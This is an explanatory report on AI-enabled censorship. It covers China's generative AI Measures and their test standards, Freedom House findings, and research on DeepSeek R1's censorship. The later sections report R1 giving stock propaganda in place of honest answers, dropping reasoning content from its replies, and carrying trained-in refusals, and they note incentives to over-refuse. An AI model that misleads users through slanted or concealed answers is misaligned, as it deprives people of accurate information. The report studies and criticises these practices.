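# AI-enabled censorship: automated content control and China's regulation of generative AI

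## How do governments use automated systems to censor?

AI-enabled censorship is the use of automated systems, including ones that learn from data, to find and suppress speech that a government forbids. On social media, search engines and messaging apps, software scans what people write or look up and blocks anything banned. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public, some governments have also tried to control what those systems write. Since August 2023, China has had binding rules for generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or sound on request. Companies now apply to chatbots many of the same techniques used earlier to filter people's posts.

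### Censorship, moderation and delegated enforcement

Censorship here means the restriction of political, social or religious speech that a government orders or compels companies to carry out. Batke and Edelson propose two tests for it in *Service-Level Censorship*, a study for the online magazine ChinaFile. The government must ask for the removal, formally or informally, and a company that refuses must face real consequences. Platforms everywhere also delete posts, often for reasons unrelated to any government. When a company enforces its own rules, such as a ban on advertising a rival platform, it is practicing content moderation.

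The software may be identical in both cases, but the consequences for users differ. Someone who dislikes a platform's rules can move to another platform, while someone who dislikes a country's censorship laws may have to leave the country, and may go to jail for breaking them. On the two tests alone, an order to remove child sexual abuse material would also count as censorship, so the definition is restricted to political, social and religious speech.

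Under delegated enforcement, governments leave the censoring to companies and punish those that fail to do it. China relies on this arrangement for speech inside the country. Its authorities can hold a company liable for illegal content even if the company did not know the content was illegal, and they mostly do not specify in advance what to look for. Some orders are specific. In August 2023, for example, authorities told platforms to remove content about a band named Slap, including its lyrics and merchandise. Otherwise, companies write their own blocklists, which differ from firm to firm. Batke and Edelson think the vagueness serves the state, because an official list would excuse platforms for leaving up anything it omitted, whereas companies that have to guess may remove borderline content too.

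Companies also have a reason to remove less, since lively content keeps users. Batke and Edelson cite the social scientist Blake Miller, who examined censored posts and company chat logs from the microblogging site Weibo and found that platforms disobey directives that conflict with their market incentives. Officials evidently suspect this. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, hired a research institute to develop a system that would post illicit material on commercial platforms and test how they responded.

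### How automated filtering works

Automated censorship usually relies on word lists. Software checks each post against a list and either deletes matching posts or sends them to a human reviewer. Listing combinations of words makes the filtering more precise. A censor at a major Chinese search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that "concentration camp" is harmless by itself and becomes sensitive only next to "Xinjiang". Reports of human-rights atrocities in Xinjiang, a northwestern region, have been heavily censored. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), a study of eight search platforms operating in China, found that some rules block all results for a query, while others allow results only from selected sources.

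Word lists are inexpensive, but for a long time users evaded them easily. Chinese has many homophones, so a writer can replace banned characters with others that sound like them. Batke and Edelson report that as late as 2015, posts disguised this way stayed online three times as long as similar undisguised posts. By 2021 the search company Baidu and Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, had begun checking for homophones, and the trick largely stopped working.

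Software can compare each uploaded picture, sound recording or video with a database of files that the operator has already banned. It typically reduces each file to a short numerical fingerprint, which makes comparison fast. If the fingerprint tolerates small changes, the software also catches cropped or recompressed copies. Matching works well for files already in the database but does not detect new material. By 2017, WeChat was automatically inspecting images to stop users from sending pictures such as the 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks in Tiananmen Square. The livestreaming company Huya said in a 2020 filing with the US securities regulator that its software compares image, sound and text with the company's databases in real time, and that human screeners then review the material.

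Trained classifiers fill that gap. People label many past posts as banned or permitted, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the two groups. The classifier then scores each new post, and the system blocks the post or sends it to a reviewer if the score is above a threshold the operator has chosen. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Lowering the threshold catches more of the posts the state wants to suppress but also flags more innocent ones, and raising it does the reverse.

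A hypothetical example shows how the errors add up. Suppose a platform carries 10 million posts a day, of which 0.1% are banned. Its classifier catches 95% of the banned posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Banned posts | Permitted posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,900 | 109,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

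Only about 9% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier is not especially bad. Banned posts are so rare that the 1% of other posts it flags by mistake outnumber them ten to one.

Whether these errors are acceptable depends on whom they harm. A government that fears a single post could start a protest will worry more about the 500 banned posts the system misses than the 99,900 permitted posts it wrongly flags, whose writers the government does not have to compensate. A user who writes ten permitted posts a day would lose one about every ten days, and the platform would lose some of the conversation that keeps people there. Human reviewers can restore some of these posts. The search-engine censor quoted above said a frontline worker handles more than 10,000 items a day. At that pace, 11 people could check every flagged post in the example, while reading every post would take 1,000.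 Reviewers would have less than three seconds per item in an eight-hour shift.

Governments cannot entirely ignore false positives. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that these errors create grievances, overwhelm security services with useless information and lead citizens to conclude that obedience won't protect them. Their evidence comes mostly from surveillance, though, such as the pandemic health codes that sent people in China into quarantine without clear explanation. Losing a post harms its author much less, and the author may never learn of it. By 2012 Weibo had begun to show users their own blocked posts as if it had published them, and in 2016 WeChat stopped telling users that it had censored a message. Hiding censorship this way probably lets a censor tolerate a higher error rate than a police force could.

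Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested an automated censorship product that a leading Chinese internet company sells. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and concluded that the product's main strength was profiling users and categorising information on a large scale. This fits the account in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* by Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, who writes that software does the initial scan while people make the final judgment, especially in ambiguous cases.

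### Language models as censors

Language models could take over part of that judgment. A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and the slant of its sources. They then train it further, using material such as sample answers and ratings of its output, until it behaves as they want. The trained model can sort a text by its meaning by following a written instruction, without a word list or a separate set of labelled examples.

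A leak reported in March 2025 partly shows how this is done. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the data on an unsecured server with links to Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that it held 300 gigabytes and 133,000 pieces of content. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), which analysed a small portion, found articles published roughly between February and December 2024, each with the same instruction attached. The instruction tells the language model to act as a data annotator and place the article in one of 38 categories, for use in "public opinion monitoring services". The three categories marked as highest priority are military matters, social developments and current affairs. Taiwan's political situation is the only explicit example in the list. When the researchers pasted the instruction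 and an article into Baidu's own chatbot, it returned a category in a format that other software can read.

This is evidence that the system sorts articles, but not that the sorting leads to deletion. The categories also include sport and culture, and the instruction is to identify what an article is about, not whether it breaks a rule. Some of the articles have since disappeared from the web, but the analysis does not link their removal to the leaked system.

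It is also not known who used the data. China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu was the source, and leaves open whether a company devised the categories or a regulator imposed them, although parts of its article treat the system as Baidu's. The customer may not have been a censor, since China's public opinion monitoring industry, which dates from about 2008, sells to corporate brands as well as to officials. In 2013, local governments made up 57% of its clients. The leak shows little more than that someone in China had prepared a language model to do the first stage of a censor's work on a large scale.

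### Freedom House's 2023 survey

China is the best-documented case, but many other governments want automated censorship too. *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is that year's edition of Freedom on the Net, a yearly survey by Freedom House, a US nonprofit that promotes democracy. It covers 70 countries, home to 88% of the world's internet users, from June 2022 to May 2023. More than 85 analysts and advisers scored each country on 21 indicators of obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. The scores add up to a total between 0 (least free) and 100. China came last for the ninth year running.

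Freedom House found that legal frameworks in at least 22 of the countries require or push social media companies to automate the removal of content. India's rules explicitly require large platforms to use automated tools against broad classes of speech, such as anything that could undermine public order or the country's sovereignty, and against content that officials have already ordered removed. In early 2023 the authorities ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat during Narendra Modi's time as the state's chief minister. Under the rules, that order also obliged both companies to scan for any further posts that shared the film.

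Vietnam first put pressure on platforms to automate through a removal deadline. Regulations of August 2022 allow the Ministry of Public Security to block a platform that does not remove "toxic" content within one day of notice. Freedom House considers this pace achievable only with automation. Vietnamese authorities have since explicitly demanded the use of AI. Nigeria's code of practice, introduced in October 2022, gives companies 48 hours to remove content after a government agency's notice. The code followed a seven-month block on Twitter, which had removed a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari appeared to threaten separatists with violence. Freedom House could not tell how far Nigeria had enforced the code since the election of a new president in February 2023.

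The figure of 22 therefore counts laws and regulations of very unequal force, including deadlines that never mention software. It does not measure how many posts machines removed or how many of those a human censor would have removed anyway. The online text of the report by Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023) gives 21 in its key findings and 22 in its body. The report's claim that AI has made censorship "more precise" is a more serious weakness, because the supporting cases concern what governments demanded and give no error rates for the filters. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson themselves warn that automated systems flag too much or flag inconsistently, especially in slang and in languages other than English.

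Governments also still use blunt methods. A record 41 governments blocked websites that carried political, social or religious speech, and at least 16 countries restricted internet connections. Iran has a technically advanced censorship system, but the protests that began in September 2022 overwhelmed it, and the authorities cut off internet service. Governments can also block platforms to make them enforce content rules. In mid-2022, Indonesia restricted access to Yahoo, PayPal and the gaming platform Steam to make them comply with a regulation that sets tight deadlines for removing content.

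According to Freedom House, chatbots such as ChatGPT could also give people in authoritarian states indirect access to information their governments suppress, because developers had trained them on text from the global internet. Some of these states reacted quickly. In February 2023 Chinese regulators ordered Tencent and the financial technology company Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their services, and Vietnamese officials warned citizens against using it. Chinese companies' own chatbots were already refusing to answer questions about Tiananmen Square.

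The US State Department's human rights bureau, the Dutch foreign ministry, Amazon, Google, Verizon, foundations and other donors helped to pay for the survey. Freedom House states that its donors do not influence its research priorities, findings or recommendations. Technology companies have an interest in how the survey judges platform regulation, although it also criticises governments for relying too much on companies to regulate themselves. Atkinson and McLaughlin (2020), in *Freedom Is Not Free License*, called the method of an earlier edition opaque and its outlook radically libertarian, and urged the State Department to stop funding the survey unless it narrowed its focus. Their objection applies most to the country scores, which rest on judgment, and much less to the account of India's or Vietnam's rules, which anyone can check against the regulations.

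### The digital dictator's dilemma

Freedom House uses the phrase "digital dictator's dilemma" to describe how undemocratic leaders gain from controlling the internet but risk public anger over the controls. On this view, automation may ease the dilemma because the state's role is not visible when a post disappears from a private platform.

The political scientist Eddie Yang has used the same phrase for a different problem, which automation makes worse. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains the old difficulty behind it, that a ruler who punishes dissent stops hearing what people think. Yang extends this to machines. People under repression avoid sensitive subjects or disguise them, so the posts available for training contain less of what a censoring system needs to recognise. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's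 *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data in which accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression rose. Yang's later abstract, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, renames the effect the "authoritarian data problem" and adds that accuracy suffers most during political crises, when a government most wants its filters to work.

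Yang finds that more data does not easily repair the damage, though data from the free world does help. Law is more doubtful about foreign data because political talk on Western platforms often looks nothing like the coded language used on Weibo. Law advises Chinese speakers abroad to write plainly so that they don't supply examples of the code. Law acknowledges that this argument is partly hopeful, and the fact that Chinese companies learned to catch homophones counts against it.

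Yang's result does not apply to word lists and file matching, which do not depend on what frightened users choose to post. It may apply less to a language model trained on text from many countries than to a classifier trained only on domestic posts, although nobody has shown this for a working censorship system. The finding about crises has better support from outside the experiment, because Iran's censors lost control during a crisis.

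### The 2026 edition

Internet shutdowns, the crudest method of censorship, were spreading three years after Freedom House described AI as a refinement of censorship. They dominate the latest Freedom on the Net, published in October 2026 and covering June 2025 to May 2026. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports that Iran imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days in January, during mass protests. Another began in February, when the United States and Israel attacked the country, and lasted about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown in the survey's history. Russia drew up a register of approved services that internet providers should keep running while they cut the rest, and restricted mobile internet in Moscow for 19 days in March. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) records at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, more than in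 any earlier year.

Vesteinsson found that lawmakers working on AI had mostly addressed narrow problems such as impersonation, sexual imagery and the labelling of synthetic content, but that some of the resulting laws reached further. India's rules of February 2026 require labels on AI-generated material. They also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove anything the authorities flag, which leaves little time for careful review and encourages platforms to remove content when in doubt. In the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, police arrested two online journalists in May 2026 under a law against AI-generated disinformation, even though the law exempts journalism. The journalists had apparently reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

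These findings do not continue the 2023 totals, because Freedom House changed both its sample and its method. It paused coverage of 34 countries and kept 38, chosen to represent a range of regions, regimes and types of control. *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that these 38 countries have about 71% of the world's internet users. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that, after the loss of US government funding, staff wrote the country summaries and consulted independent experts on only some of them.

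Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries (42%), compared with 29 of 70 (41%) in 2023. The similarity means little because Freedom House chose the 38 countries for variety, not as a random sample of the 70. The main 2026 report also does not repeat the earlier counts of 22 legal frameworks and 41 governments that blocked websites, so it cannot show whether either number has risen. Changes within one country, such as India's shorter deadline, are easier to follow.

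## What does China require of a generative AI service?

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the 2023 Measures). The CAC and six other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes them as the world's first binding legal instrument specifically for generative AI. Chinese regulators often use "interim" rules to try out an approach before lawmakers write a higher-level law.

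### Whom the Measures cover

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China, according to the English text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. That includes companies that provide generative AI through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the Cyberspace Administration of China to notify other agencies, which can then block the service.

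The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can give its staff a chatbot, and a laboratory can train a model with no political restrictions, without breaching the Measures. Once an organisation opens a service to the public, it takes on duties that also cover how it trained the model.

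### Core socialist values and the forbidden list

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the country. Freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are goals for society, and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness are for individuals. In China, the Party decides what these widely accepted words mean, and its idea of democracy includes its own leadership.

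The same clause prohibits separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. It also bans content that endangers national interests, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, as well as "fake and harmful information". Many countries ban some of this, such as incitement to terrorism, but harm to the nation's image is much harder to recognise. An accurate answer about a famine or a corrupt official might count as harm, and the Measures contain no exception for true statements.

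Under Article 9, the provider is responsible, as the producer, for the content its service generates. Zou and Zhang note that no earlier Chinese regulation treated AI service providers this way. Previous rules distinguished content producers from technical service providers.

Broad prohibitions and direct responsibility together give companies a reason to refuse too many questions. Suppose a company gains one unit of value from each acceptable answer and loses 99 from each answer that officials consider illegal. It benefits from answering only if the chance of an official objection is below 1%. At 2%, it does better to refuse, even though 98 out of 100 such answers would have caused no trouble. Vague wording makes this worse, as Batke and Edelson argued about social media platforms. It also makes things harder for a chatbot company that it cannot read its model's answers before users ask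 for them.

### Training, correction, filing and penalties

Article 7 requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to improve the training data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Where people label the data, Article 8 requires providers to set clear labelling rules, carry out spot checks and train the labellers.

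Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The training is meant to stop the model from producing similar content for anyone, whereas deleting a social media post doesn't prevent its author from writing another. Providers must also act against people who use the service for illegal activities, with measures ranging from warnings to suspension, and must keep records and report to the authorities.

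Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures do not define the quoted phrase. Article 19 lets officials inspect any provider, which must then explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms and give technical help.

Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Conduct that breaks public security or criminal law can also lead to punishment under those laws.

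### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC had published a stricter draft on 11 April 2023 (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated into English by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). It covered research and development as well as public services, and required providers to submit a security assessment to the CAC before launching any public service. Generated content had to be "true and accurate", a standard that no language model could meet reliably. Providers had three months to retrain a model to prevent a repeat violation, and faced fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) in serious cases that other laws did not cover.

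The final text exempts work not offered to the public and limits the assessment to services that could influence public opinion. Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate, but no longer have to guarantee its accuracy. The final text also drops the three-month deadline and the fine, though the laws named in Article 21 have their own fines. Sun and Zeng write in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the final version "merely" requires providers to stop, block and remove illegal content. This understates Article 14, which still includes retraining.

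In the final text, regulators reduced the technical and commercial burden on companies but did not shorten the list of forbidden political content. They dropped the draft's clause on content that might upset the economic or social order, and added bans on content that harms the nation's image, harms national interests or undermines social stability.

Most commentators noticed that the final rules were less burdensome than the draft. Reuters, cited in The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, found them milder in tone. Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to comments from legal experts and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and point to new articles that promote innovation. They also found one provision stricter, reading Article 19 as giving inspectors access to the training data and algorithms themselves, where the draft required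 only descriptions. Zou and Zhang see a shift towards developing the industry, but think the provisions on content still tend to put security first.

### How the broad standard becomes a test

Two technical documents give companies something they can count, since they cannot measure whether a chatbot upholds patriotism or harmony. A national standards committee published the first, TC260-003, in February 2024. It is translated as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The second is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025 and translated as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft both, and DeepSeek also helped draft the second.

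Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values and largely repeat Article 4, and nine concern discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information, so a service can fail a test for non-political reasons. The main figures are the same in both documents.

| What the company tests | Size of the list or sample | Required result |
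|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | At least 200 entries for each core-values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk |
| Generated content | At least 2,000 questions, of which the company asks at least 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, of which the company asks at least 300 | At least 95% refused |
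| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, of which the company asks at least 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Each source of training data | A random sample | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" material |
| Training data after filtering | At least 4,000 items checked by hand, and at least 10% of the data checked by software | At least 96% acceptable by hand and 98% by software |

A company that asks all 500 questions in each set passes if its model refuses at least 475 in the first set and at most 25 in the second. If it asks 300 from each set, the smallest sample permitted, the model must refuse at least 285 in the first and at most 15 in the second.

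The ceiling on refusals stops a chatbot from passing by declining every question, which would earn it a perfect score on the first set. The second set, of questions it should answer, must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with topics such as geography and health. A company therefore cannot block every question about Chinese politics and has to train the model to give answers that officials will accept. Those answers may mislead users more than refusals do, because a refusal at least shows that something is missing.

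The ceiling on refusals is still a weak protection against over-censorship. The company writes the questions itself and may include as few as 20 on each required topic. A model that refused all 20 questions about history and answered the other 480 would pass, with a refusal rate of 4%. The company can also choose easy questions, such as when a dynasty began.

Both documents define model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. A service filter, which is a check placed around the model to block questions or answers, therefore would not help the model reach 90% on the test of generated content. The model itself has to produce acceptable text, which creates pressure for trained-in censorship, meaning refusals or slanted answers that the model has learned. Both documents also require companies to use keywords, classifiers or similar tools to screen what users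 type. Under TC260-003, companies should suspend users who enter illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets companies set those numbers themselves.

*Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, which Yu wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2024, describes the same two layers. Yu thinks that CAC-approved models have probably been trained to align with official values, and that a keyword filter then makes users restart the conversation if a sensitive term appears.

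Companies must check their training data in two stages. If a sample shows that more than 5% of a website's content is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not use the site. If the share is 5% or less, it may collect the data but must filter it before use. The company then checks at least 4,000 items from all its training data by hand, and no more than 4% of them (160 out of 4,000) may be unacceptable. Companies that use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. TC260-003 also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard's training data requirements don't include this ban, though its general ban on illegal material may cover much of the same information.

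It is unclear how legally binding these figures are. Zou and Zhang describe TC260-003 as mandatory, and the document instructs companies to submit an assessment based on it when they file. But companies may explain a failure or show that a different method works equally well, and the minimum of 10,000 keywords is only a recommendation. The 2025 version is labeled GB/T, which means it is a recommended national standard. It keeps the 5% limit for each data source and the 90% output requirement in its main text, but moves the keyword library, the question banks and the refusal rates to an appendix "for reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the translations, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

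### Filing in practice

Companies may carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone else. Under TC260-003, at least three senior people, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house report. The state is again delegating enforcement to the company, which writes the test, takes it and is accountable for the result.

In practice, filing works much like approval, although the word suggests that a company only has to notify the regulator. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had "received approval" to offer services to the public by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Measures took effect. In 2024, 238 services completed filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025, which brought the total to 748. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according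 to a November notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That means 497 services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

The CAC's local offices run a simpler procedure, called registration, for apps that directly call a model already filed. They had registered 955 apps by the same date. Apps already in use must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number. If a model loses its approval, the apps built on it could be affected too, so the CAC can influence many products through fewer models. The notice does not give the number of applications rejected or sent back, so the totals indicate the system's reach but not its strictness.

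Two later sets of rules also affect content, though less directly. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded labels. The labels help platforms identify synthetic material for review, but the labelling requirement does not prohibit any opinion. In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments announced rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers must manage security at every stage, from deployment to closure. The rules took effect in July, and one service that imitates human interaction was among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October.

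### The campaigns against AI misuse

The CAC also enforces its rules through campaigns lasting a few months, in which officials and platforms focus on certain kinds of violation. In late 2025 it was acting against AI misuse such as impersonation, according to *China TMT* (2025), a bulletin by the law firm Bird & Bird. A larger campaign followed in 2026. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) that by early September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps.

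These figures do not show how much political censorship took place, because Xinhua does not break down the total of 5.61 million items. The campaign's named targets were false information made with AI, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people, and content that violates the rights of minors. The CAC's published examples included accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to pose as public figures, and AI characters with sexually explicit profiles or dialogue. Most governments restrict at least some of this material, and much of it falls outside the definition of censorship used in this report. "False information" is the exception, because officials can apply the label to a political claim they dislike as easily as to a fraud.

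The total is uncertain. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, had already reported in July that the first stage of the campaign removed more than 6 million items and dealt with over 14,000 AI products. A running total cannot fall, so the two reports must be counting different things, and neither explains the difference.

The campaign may have affected political content indirectly, because a company that improves its filters to catch fraud can also use them on political speech. Xinhua reports that Beijing's regulators told platforms to improve their detection of new variants of banned material, and that the companies behind chatbots such as Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and output.

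### The case for the rules and the case against them

The Chinese government presents the Measures as a way to pursue development and security together, and Article 3 gives the two equal weight. Several provisions protect users in ways that have little to do with politics. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, must take steps to prevent children from relying too heavily on their services, and must give people a way to complain. Chinese critics can also argue within this official framework. The legal scholar Wang Liming, whom Zou and Zhang cite, argues that the greatest danger for China is falling behind technologically, which is an argument for lighter rules.

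Yao and Li, other Chinese scholars cited by Zou and Zhang, argue that the Measures burden companies too heavily by making the same company responsible for both producing content and policing it. Zou and Zhang defend treating providers as producers, because companies shape a model's answers through training, but propose a "safe harbour" that would exempt a company from liability if it met set conditions. US copyright law similarly protects internet providers that promptly remove infringing material after a valid notice. Zou and Zhang also criticise the Measures for giving users no way to appeal when a provider wrongly suspends them.

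Developers elsewhere use alignment training to make models behave in line with human values. Yu objects that in China it has become a powerful tool for the government to restrict what chatbots say. Yu also found that the leading Chinese models could still answer open-ended questions well on subjects that were not sensitive.

A safe harbour would reduce the incentive to over-censor, because a company that had followed the required procedure would lose less from a single bad answer. It would not address Yu's objection, since Article 4 would still forbid the same political content.

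## How does DeepSeek censor its answers?

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025, when it released a model called R1. Before answering, R1 writes a chain of thought, text that works through the question. DeepSeek runs R1 on its own service and has also published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run or alter it. Researchers can therefore study the model with and without the company's controls.

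### Where a company can control an answer

DeepSeek's censorship starts with a filter in the service, which blocks some questions before they reach the model and returns an error or a stock message instead.

The next is trained-in censorship in the model itself, which China's official tests encourage.

The last method is a filter that the service applies to the answer. Chatbots usually display text while the model is still writing it, so a filter may detect a forbidden subject only after the user has read several sentences. The app can then replace the text with a stock refusal. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents, records what looks like such a filter. An agent was describing research on DeepSeek's censorship when its text broke off mid-sentence. A line in Chinese followed, declining to answer for the time being and suggesting another topic, and then an error message appeared.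 A model that had learned to refuse would be unlikely to stop there and switch languages. The incident illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence about DeepSeek's own app.

People who run the open weights on their own computers bypass both filters, so any remaining refusals come from the weights. When the company's service refuses a question that the downloaded model answers, a filter is the likely reason, but the company may also be running a different version of the model or adding hidden instructions to each conversation.

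### R1 on DeepSeek's own service

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. The researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a "social issue in China". For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

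Twelve of the 646 topics (1.9%) produced no answer. For four of them, the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" with a code that normally means something is wrong with the request, which suggests a filter on the question. The other eight responses were blank, which a filter on either the question or the answer could explain.

For another 72 topics (11.1% of the 646), R1's chain of thought used words from the topic but its answer used none of them. Qiu and colleagues found these cases with a relevance score:

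relevance score = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the chain of thought) × 100

If four topic words appear in the reasoning and one appears in the answer, the score is 25. If none appears in the answer, the score is 0 and the answer counts as censored. Censorship was most common in answers about the legal system, politics and history. The researchers found none in answers about the environment, technology or the baseline topics.

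Counting words is a crude way to detect censorship. An answer scores 0 if it discusses a protest without repeating its name, and can score 100 if it repeats the name and then praises the government's response. The baseline also has only 20 answers. Even if R1 dropped the topic words from 11.1% of its answers on every subject, a sample of that size would contain no such case about 9% of the time.

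The full range of scores is stronger evidence, since the sensitive topics scored lower than the baseline by a statistically significant margin. But every sensitive question mentioned China and no baseline question did, so R1 may answer questions about all Chinese social issues differently, including uncensored ones.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate how R1 would have answered without censorship. They gave its chain of thought to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and treated V3's reply as the "expected" answer. Compared with these replies, R1's actual answers about specific events often lacked words such as "transparency" and "fact". Its answers on broader themes more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

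This is weak evidence of what R1 would otherwise have said. V3 is a different model with some trained-in censorship of its own, and it received notes, whereas R1 received a question. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which V3 may have copied from R1's notes on how to write a balanced reply. The results for "influence" are also hard to interpret. R1 used the word less than expected on specific events, which the researchers interpreted as suppression, and more than expected on broad themes, which they interpreted as a possible trace of propaganda.

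The study also cannot show why words in DeepSeek's reasoning are missing from its answers. Training could cause this gap, but so could a filter applied between the reasoning and the answer, and DeepSeek's technical report does not say whether there is one.

### R1 without the company's filters

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested the published model instead of DeepSeek's chatbot. They drew up 96 sensitive categories from China Digital Times, collected related questions from Reddit and Twitter, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more. They dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful. This mattered because an older set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political subjects contained many dangerous requests, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. They then put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the ones it censored, which left about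 10,030 prompts in English.

Because of that selection, the 10,030 prompts show how R1 censors but not how often. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its reasoning and produced a stock passage in favour of China. For example, it answered a question about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement with the claim that Taiwan had always been part of China, and gave no history of the movement. R1 refused openly in the other 2.7% of cases, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship.

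A second test gives a better idea of how often R1 censors questions, because the researchers did not select the questions based on R1's responses. They generated 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, 2,880 in all. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's economic campaign of 1958 to 1962, which led to a famine.

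R1's censorship depended on the form and language of the request as well as its subject. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they had R1 summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. But R1 censored 99.6% of the 10,030 prompts when they were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The figure for English is 100% only because of how the researchers chose the prompts, so the test does not show that R1 censors English more than Chinese.

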